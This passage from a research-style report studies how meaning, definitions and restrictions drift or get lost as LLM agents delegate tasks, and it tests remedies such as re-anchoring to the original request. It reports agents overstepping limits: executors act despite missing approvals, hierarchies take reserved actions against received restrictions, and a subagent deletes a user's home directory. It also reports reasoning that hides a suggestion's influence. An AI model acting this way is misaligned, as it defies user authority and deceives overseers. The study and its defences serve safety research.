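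| What the second model received | Claude, weaker to stronger | GPT, weaker to stronger | Claude, stronger to weaker | GPT, stronger to weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Summary by the second model | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| No trace | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

A stronger model did better without the weaker model's trace, by 12 percentage points in the GPT pair. Reading Haiku's full trace and continuing from it also brought the cost to $1.61 a task, while using Opus alone would have cost $0.72 a task and solved more of them. Weaker models, by contrast, did about five points worse without the stronger model's trace. They also took more steps to finish, probably because they had to repeat work the first model had already done.

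A decomposer is often a stronger model than its leaves, so the last two columns are closer to delegated work. But the experiment tests how well a model continues a task, while a leaf has to understand a new one. The second model always had the original description of the fault, so the trace mainly added what the first model had tried and found. The figures don't measure how many misreadings a trace would prevent, but they do show that extra context can hurt a capable model and that a good summary can work about as well as the full record.

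A smaller test by Ganz and colleagues is somewhat closer to the manager's case, because the simulated user revealed the requirements a few at a time. The second model always got the full trace. With the Claude pair, finishing with the stronger model recovered 86% of its advantage over the weaker one, while starting with it recovered 31%. The choice of second model mattered more because only that model had the complete request.

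### More context leaves less to check

Suppose the decomposer sends the leaf the full conversation, and the leaf finds the manager's remarks and returns 410. The answer is right, but the instruction in the plan still reads "Count the active customers in Q3". Someone who reads only the plan can't tell which definition the leaf used. If the company reuses that instruction next quarter in a fresh conversation, the leaf may well return a count of open accounts.

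A leaf that sees the whole conversation might also base its reading on information it shouldn't use. Suppose the manager had mentioned expecting an average of about $1,300. The leaf could calculate that 640 customers would give an average of $1,281 and 410 would give $2,000, then choose the reading that fits the manager's guess. The log would contain a sensible instruction and a plausible count, but no sign that the guess had influenced the choice.

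Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) tested free step-by-step reasoning, answering subquestions in separate contexts, and writing and answering subquestions in one shared context. The last two methods differ mainly in how much context the model has when it answers each subquestion, so comparing them bears directly on whether more context would prevent misreading.

| | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions, shared context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
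|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost to a user's wrong suggestion (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

With a shared context, the model kept nearly all its accuracy, but a wrong suggestion from the user lowered that accuracy by 29 points, more than with ordinary reasoning. The model never mentioned the suggestion in the reasoning that the researchers checked, so a reader of the log couldn't have seen the suggestion's influence. Splitting the question into parts evidently wasn't enough to keep the suggestion out, and most of the protection came from separating the contexts. Separation didn't help against every bias, since all three methods held up about equally well when the researchers made "A" the correct choice in every example in the prompt.

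Current models may resist suggestions better or write clearer subquestions, but the trade-off still makes sense. Isolation kept out both the user's bad guess and the manager's definition of "active" because a separate context excludes everything the decomposer doesn't write down.

Isolation also makes the quality of the instructions more important. Radhakrishnan and colleagues added examples to the prompt partly to prevent unclear subquestions, but the model still wrote some, and when one came back unanswered, it sometimes asked the same subquestion again instead of fixing it. A leaf that reports that an instruction is unclear therefore helps little unless the decomposer rewrites the instruction.

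People also struggle to judge a step in isolation. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought split short arguments for claims about film reviews into steps and showed each participant one step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Together, participants could identify some of the bad arguments, because a false claim often needed an implausible step. But they disagreed widely about whether particular steps were valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of only a few steps. Limiting the context kept each judgement small enough to inspect, but it also removed some of the information people needed to judge well.

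The decomposer can get some of the benefits of both approaches by quoting the manager's relevant remarks in the instruction. The leaf then has the manager's definition, and anyone who opens the log can see what the leaf was given. A clarifying question has much the same effect if the system records it. If the leaf asks what "active" means and the decomposer replies "bought something between 1 July and 30 September", the exchange adds two short lines to the log, which the manager can check in seconds. Both methods still depend on someone noticing that the word needs a definition.

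## Does meaning drift across many handoffs?

If the decomposer quotes the manager's definition and writes directly to the leaf, the definition has to survive only one handoff. In a larger system, a decomposer can pass part of the job to another decomposer, which writes instructions of its own. An invented chain shows how the customer count could change along the way:

1. Count the accounts that bought something between 1 July and 30 September.
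2. Count the accounts with activity between 1 July and 30 September.
3. Count the active accounts in the July-to-September quarter.
4. Count the accounts open at the end of the July-to-September quarter.

Each instruction is a passable paraphrase of the one before it, but a leaf would return 410 for the original and 640 for the last version. Such a change over successive rewritings is usually called *semantic drift*. A manager who compared each message only with the previous one might approve all three rewritings.

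### Two models of a chain

If each handoff keeps the meaning with probability *q*, independently of the others, the meaning survives *n* handoffs with probability *q*ⁿ. With *q* = 0.95 and 20 handoffs, this is about 0.36. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to chains of delegation. With an assumed, unmeasured loss of 3% of the user's intent per handoff, a chain of five agents loses 14.1% of that intent and a chain of ten loses 26.3%.

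In this model, nothing ever restores a lost meaning. But a later call may notice that an instruction doesn't fit the rest of the job and correct it. Suppose each handoff loses a correct meaning with probability 0.05 and restores a lost one with probability 0.45. If *f*ₙ is the probability that the meaning is right after *n* handoffs, then

*f*ₙ₊₁ = 0.95*f*ₙ + 0.45(1 − *f*ₙ) = 0.45 + 0.5*f*ₙ.

Starting from *f*₀ = 1, this gives

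*f*ₙ = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5ⁿ,

which soon settles at 0.9. At that level, losses (0.05 × 0.9) and repairs (0.45 × 0.1) balance. The table compares this with no repair and with a small chance of repair.

| Handoffs | No repair | Repair probability 0.01 | Repair probability 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| In the long run | 0 | 0.17 | 0.90 |

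All three chains lose meaning at the same rate, so the outcome of a long chain depends mostly on repair. A call that receives only "Count the accounts open at the end of the quarter" could restore the purchase definition only by a lucky guess, which puts it near the 0.01 column. A call that also receives the original instruction could restore it much more often.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that later agents repaired some earlier errors when every agent had the original prompt and all the earlier answers. They ran 500 chains of models on questions from ten fields, broke each answer into separate claims and scored how far the claims lacked factual support. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents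 seem to have removed some errors and damaged a few correct statements. The study tested facts about the world, which a model can often correct from its training, whereas general knowledge would not tell a model what this manager meant by "active".

Both models of a chain also make assumptions that don't hold in real systems. They treat every handoff as equally risky, although turning a conversation into instructions is harder than forwarding a finished instruction. They treat meaning as either intact or lost, but a leaf given "accounts with activity" might still count purchases. They also treat handoffs as independent, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that adapt to each other until they share a reading of the task that the user never intended. Each agent checks its input against information that by then includes the other agents' reading, so none of them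 notices a problem.

### Chains of translations and stories

The longest experiments on drift resemble the children's game of telephone. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. The texts were 100 to 200 words long, with 150 each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. After each round, they compared the English version with the original by measuring overlap in wording and by calculating FActScore, for which a judge model splits a text into small factual statements and checks each against the original.

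In one news item, a lorry driver had to pay a fine after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds of translation through Thai, most of the story was intact. After ten, the story was that a bus received a $50,000 fine because a large rock fell off it. After 100, it was that a small car received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock.

On the news texts, facts disappeared about four and a half times as fast through Thai as through French with Llama-3.1-8B, and more than five times as fast with Mistral-7B. When the two models shared the work at random, the results through French were worse than with either model alone, while the results through Thai fell between the two. Lower randomness and stricter prompts reduced the distortion. Both models were small even at the time, and a current model would presumably distort the texts much more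 slowly.

An earlier study looked at where such chains end up. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 calls, with five runs for each text. Each call had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, are now history, but the method is still useful. Perez and colleagues measured four properties of every text: how toxic, positive, difficult and long it was. They then fitted a straight line that predicted a property's final value from its initial value:

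final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

If the slope *s* is near 1, texts that start far apart stay far apart. If it is near 0, they all end up near the same point, which Perez and colleagues call an *attractor*. They found that attractors were stronger for more open-ended tasks, and stronger for toxicity than for length.

The idea also applies to the customer count, though nobody seems to have tested it there. Without context, a model tends to read "active customers" in the usual sense, so the open-account reading may be an attractor. A chain could easily slip from "bought something" to "active" and then to "open", but it would be much less likely to slip back. The meaning would then drift steadily towards the usual sense, and adding more calls to the chain wouldn't average the drift out.

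Huang and colleagues ran a shorter test that is closer to office work. It used an advertising pipeline with three handoffs, in which each later agent saw only what the previous one had written. GPT-5 rated the drift on a scale of 1 to 10, and the researchers describe it as pervasive. But an advertising agent is supposed to rewrite its material, and it can be hard to tell a livelier description from a false one, so a high drift score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent did the wrong task.

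The kind of task evidently also affects drift when models discuss a problem rather than forward a text. *Stay Focused* examined multi-turn debates between several models. The debates drifted from the original problem in 76% to 89% of cases on text-generation tasks, but in only 7% to 21% on highly complex tasks. Eight experts read 170 of the debates that had drifted, and the most common problems were a lack of progress (35%), poor feedback (26%) and a lack of clarity (25%).

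Task instructions may drift less than stories do. They are usually short, and systems rarely have anything like 50 levels of delegation. An instruction that has turned into nonsense will also probably fail when a model call tries to carry it out, whereas a nonsensical story can be retold indefinitely.

On the other hand, a small change can do more harm to an instruction. "Count the accounts that bought something between 1 July and 30 September" and "Count the accounts that were open between 1 July and 30 September" share ten of their twelve words. They would score as very similar on a measure of word overlap, but the second count would include accounts that bought nothing. Some changes are also intentional, since a decomposer has to write something narrower than the user's request. A fair test of drift in instructions would have to check whether each leaf did its intended part of the job,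 and none of the telephone experiments did that.

### When a requirement becomes a remark

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* comes much closer to delegated work because it tests whether the next agent still follows an instruction. Each task contained a *blocker*, a condition that someone had to meet before an action was allowed. In one task, a user wanted to send a vendor summary to an outside party before a deadline, but company policy required a security review first and nobody had approved it.

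A reviewer model with the full context identified the blocker. Another call then wrote a handoff, and an executor chose an action from a fixed list. The executor received the handoff and some task details, but not the full policy or the approval record. In the vendor example, the handoff still mentioned the security review but described it as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor noted that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

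The researchers divided a blocker into four parts: the order to stop, the unmet condition, the person or team that can resolve it, and a safe alternative. They measured three things:

- *Preservation*: the handoff still makes the action depend on meeting the condition.
- *Deactivation*: the condition has become weaker or disappeared. The topic may still be there, but only as a caveat or an optional check.
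- *Forbidden action*: the executor chooses an action that the original task prohibits.

The main experiment had 1,296 runs across six model configurations, and the reviewer had correctly identified the blocker in every run. When the handoff carried the blocker forward unchanged, there were no deactivations or forbidden actions. The table shows five ways a handoff can weaken a blocker and the strongest version of each that the study tested.

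| What weakens the blocker | Example | Deactivation (%) | Forbidden action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression over several steps | The summary omits that approval for one ticket doesn't cover a copy of it | 97.2 | 31.9 |
| Absorption into a plan | The plan treats redacting a document as enough preparation for sharing it | 65.3 | 29.2 |
| Repeated agreement | Successive notes call the risk low until the objection looks settled | 76.4 | 33.3 |
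| Deferred ownership | The handoff leaves someone later, whom it doesn't name, to check the approval | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| Precedent | The handoff relies on an approval from an earlier, similar case | 38.3 | 24.2 |

The 97.2% figure comes from runs in which one model call wrote both the whole imagined sequence of steps and the final summary, so it doesn't measure the effect of many separate handoffs. When the summaries had to keep a fixed structure, deactivation was 27.8% and no executor took a forbidden action.

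A second comparison looked at compression more gradually, with 48 runs at each level.

| Handoff | Simulated steps | Deactivation (%) | Forbidden action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker carried forward unchanged | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Light summary | 1 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Normal handoff | 2 | 100.0 | 54.2 |
| Compressed handoff | 3 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| Aggressive compression | 4 | 100.0 | 79.2 |

With light summaries, a quarter of the blockers had already lost their force, but every executor still behaved correctly, so checking only the system's actions would have revealed no problem. If one step kept the blocker 75% of the time, two independent steps should have kept it 56% of the time, but the two-step summaries never kept it. The number of steps wasn't the only difference, however. The structure of the summary also changed, and the longest versions added pressure to deliver.

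The researchers then tested two repairs on the same 64 weakened handoffs, with two executors. In the first, they added all four parts of the blocker back. The share of runs in which the executor recognised the blocker rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In the second, they left the handoffs unchanged and told the executor to check for visible authorisation. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs were still defective, so another agent that later used one without the check could easily make the original mistake.

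The order to stop had the largest effect. In a related test with fresh handoffs, adding that order alone reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet condition reduced them to 73.4%. The experiment's design partly explains this, because the executor had standing instructions to obey an explicit blocker and not to treat a caveat as one. Still, the result suggests that handoffs should give the leaf the manager's definition as an instruction, such as "count only accounts that bought something." A note that "the manager mentioned purchases" keeps the topic but omits what to do with it. The same problem appeared when short summaries kept the facts but omitted the limits on their use.

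Deactivation rates varied widely between models. Pooled over the conditions, including those that left the blocker intact, the rate was 70.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro without its reasoning mode and 22.7% for GPT-5.4-mini. In a smaller follow-up, it was 2.9% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. The tasks were synthetic, and the study deliberately exposed the handoffs to pressures that weaken a requirement, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call the general problem *constraint drift* in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*.

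### Drift or an early mistake?

A wrong answer at the end of a chain doesn't prove that the meaning drifted. The first call may have misread the request, and every later call may have followed that reading. For example, if the first call misread the request and wrote "Count the open accounts", 20 perfect handoffs would deliver that same wrong instruction to the last call.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) separated the two problems in *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*. They studied tasks in which an agent must identify one person, account, event, document or support ticket and keep acting on it. In one example, a calendar contains four meetings called "Weekly Sync". The user asks for the customer-facing one and later says "reschedule that meeting" and "cancel it". Each step was a separate model call that received the new instruction and a record of earlier steps.

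A run counted as *drift* when the agent acted on the right item first and a wrong one later. It counted as *propagation* when the agent's first choice was wrong and the agent acted on a wrong item more than once. No run can count as both, so any effect that a remedy for one has on the other stays visible.

Without interference, the agents drifted in 18% of the runs that had started correctly. In the 128 runs with at least three scored actions, the rate of wrong choices rose from 3% in the first two actions to 28% in the third. Locking the first identifier and making every later step use it eliminated drift.

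Suresh Babu and Indukuri then planted a wrong identifier at the start of 1,280 runs, 160 for each of eight models. The table shows the results. An agent's question counts as unnecessary if the instructions and records were enough to identify the item.

| Method | Actions on the wrong item | Unnecessary questions | Runs completed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 907 | 743 | 29.2 |
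| Lock the first identifier | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0.0 |
| Same model rereads the original instruction | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5 |
| Small second model rereads it | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2 |

The lock tripled the number of wrong actions. With Claude Opus 4.5, they rose from 52 to 442. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had set the lock to the wrong item, but the comparison also shows that agents without a lock often recovered from the planted mistake by themselves. In one kind of task, the mistake spread when an agent with the wrong account also emailed that account's owner.

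Rereading worked much better. Before each action, a second call received the phrase that had first identified the item, together with the list of candidates, and replaced the agent's choice if its own was different. Even Nova Micro, a small and cheap model, cut wrong actions by 79% in this role. But unnecessary questions nearly tripled, and slightly fewer runs succeeded than with no protection. Rereading mostly turned wrong actions into questions. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that some of those questions may have been sensible, since the agent had received a record that contradicted the instruction.

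The same choice arises with the customer count. A system could store "active means open account" after the first step and carry that misreading into every later report. Storing the definition helps only if somebody has checked it or later calls can compare it with what the manager wrote.

### Going back to the original request

Referring later calls back to the original request gives them a way to correct misreadings, which a chain of rewritings lacks. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on permissions. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asked for some work and reserved certain actions for later approval. In one, the agents had to check pending payments to suppliers and prepare a batch, but not issue or post anything until the user approved, even though the tool for issuing payments was available.

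Xu and colleagues cite a real case from July 2026. A user asked a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent that had access to all the files, though the user's request had never authorised that access.

The experiment compared a single agent, networks of equal agents, and hierarchies with one to three levels of supervisors above the agents that used the tools. Across five models, agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks when they worked alone, 0.7% in networks and 11.7% in hierarchies. Hierarchies also finished the required work in 97.1% of tasks, compared with about 86% for the other two. The next table averages the results for each depth over the same five models. A judge model decided whether the user's restriction had weakened or disappeared by the time it reached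 the agent that acted.

| Levels of supervisors | Tasks with an unauthorised action (%) | Tasks in which the restriction weakened or disappeared (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 19.8 | 12.9 |

Unauthorised actions rose steeply with depth, but lost restrictions did not. Even with three levels, 71.9% of the losses occurred at the first handoff. This contradicts the assumption of a constant loss rate and makes long chains look more reliable. A hypothetical chain that loses the meaning 10% of the time at the first handoff and 1% at each later one would preserve it through 20 handoffs with probability 0.9 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.74. If every handoff had a 10% loss rate, the probability would be about 0.12. If there is time to inspect only one message, the first instruction is probably the best choice.

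The table also suggests that drift isn't the main reason deep hierarchies overstep. With three levels, Qwen3.7 Plus took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found a lost restriction in only 1.3%. The judge missed about one in six losses in a comparison with human labels, far too few to explain the difference. In most of these runs, the agents seem to have received the restriction and acted against it. Xu and colleagues put more weight on how the task is restated between the user and the agents with the tools, but their figures are at least as strong evidence of disobedience.

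GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. Averaged over the multi-agent designs, it lost the restriction in 44.7% of tasks, the highest rate of any model, and 92% of those losses came at the first handoff. But Sol rarely took a reserved action, so the losses had little effect when every agent was Sol. When Sol led a hierarchy of cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano agents, unauthorised actions rose to 24.9%, compared with 1.0% for all-Sol hierarchies and about 9% for all-Nano ones. Companies often combine a strong decomposer with cheaper leaf agents, and testing either model separately wouldn't have revealed this problem.

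Xu and colleagues compared two defences. In the re-anchored version, a separate agent read the user's original request and the list of tools, then wrote a rule for each tool. Each rule marked the tool as allowed now, allowed after approval, or never allowed, and limited what it could be used for. A program checked every tool call against these rules, regardless of the messages between agents. In the other version, each agent passed the rules to the next and could keep or tighten them but not loosen them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this remedy for intent lost in delegation.

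| | Rules from the original request | Rules passed down the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Fewer with every set of models | None |
| Required tool calls blocked (%) | At most 3.5 | Up to 54.5 |
| Largest change in tasks completed (points) | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| Extra tokens (%) | 6.6–19.3 | 16.2–42.0 |

Rules passed down the chain prevented every unauthorised action but also stopped much of the work. Earlier agents couldn't predict which tools later ones would need, so they made the rules too strict. Xu and colleagues conclude that a system shouldn't rely on handoffs to preserve a restriction, because restrictions get lost in those same handoffs. Their main runs automatically approved every request for confirmation, so a system that waits for a real user might complete less work.

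Re-anchoring worked here because the restriction was in the request. The manager's latest request doesn't define "active", so the system would also have to keep the manager's two earlier remarks and pass them word for word to every call that needs them, including any clarifier placed between agents.

The check in *MasDrift* was also easier than a check on meaning would be. A program can detect that an agent is trying to issue a payment, but a query for open accounts and a query for buyers both use the same permitted database tool. Catching the misreading would require comparing the query's conditions with the manager's remarks. If the manager's remark were ambiguous, such as "dead accounts don't count" with no further explanation, a model could reread the exact words at every call and still choose the wrong customers.
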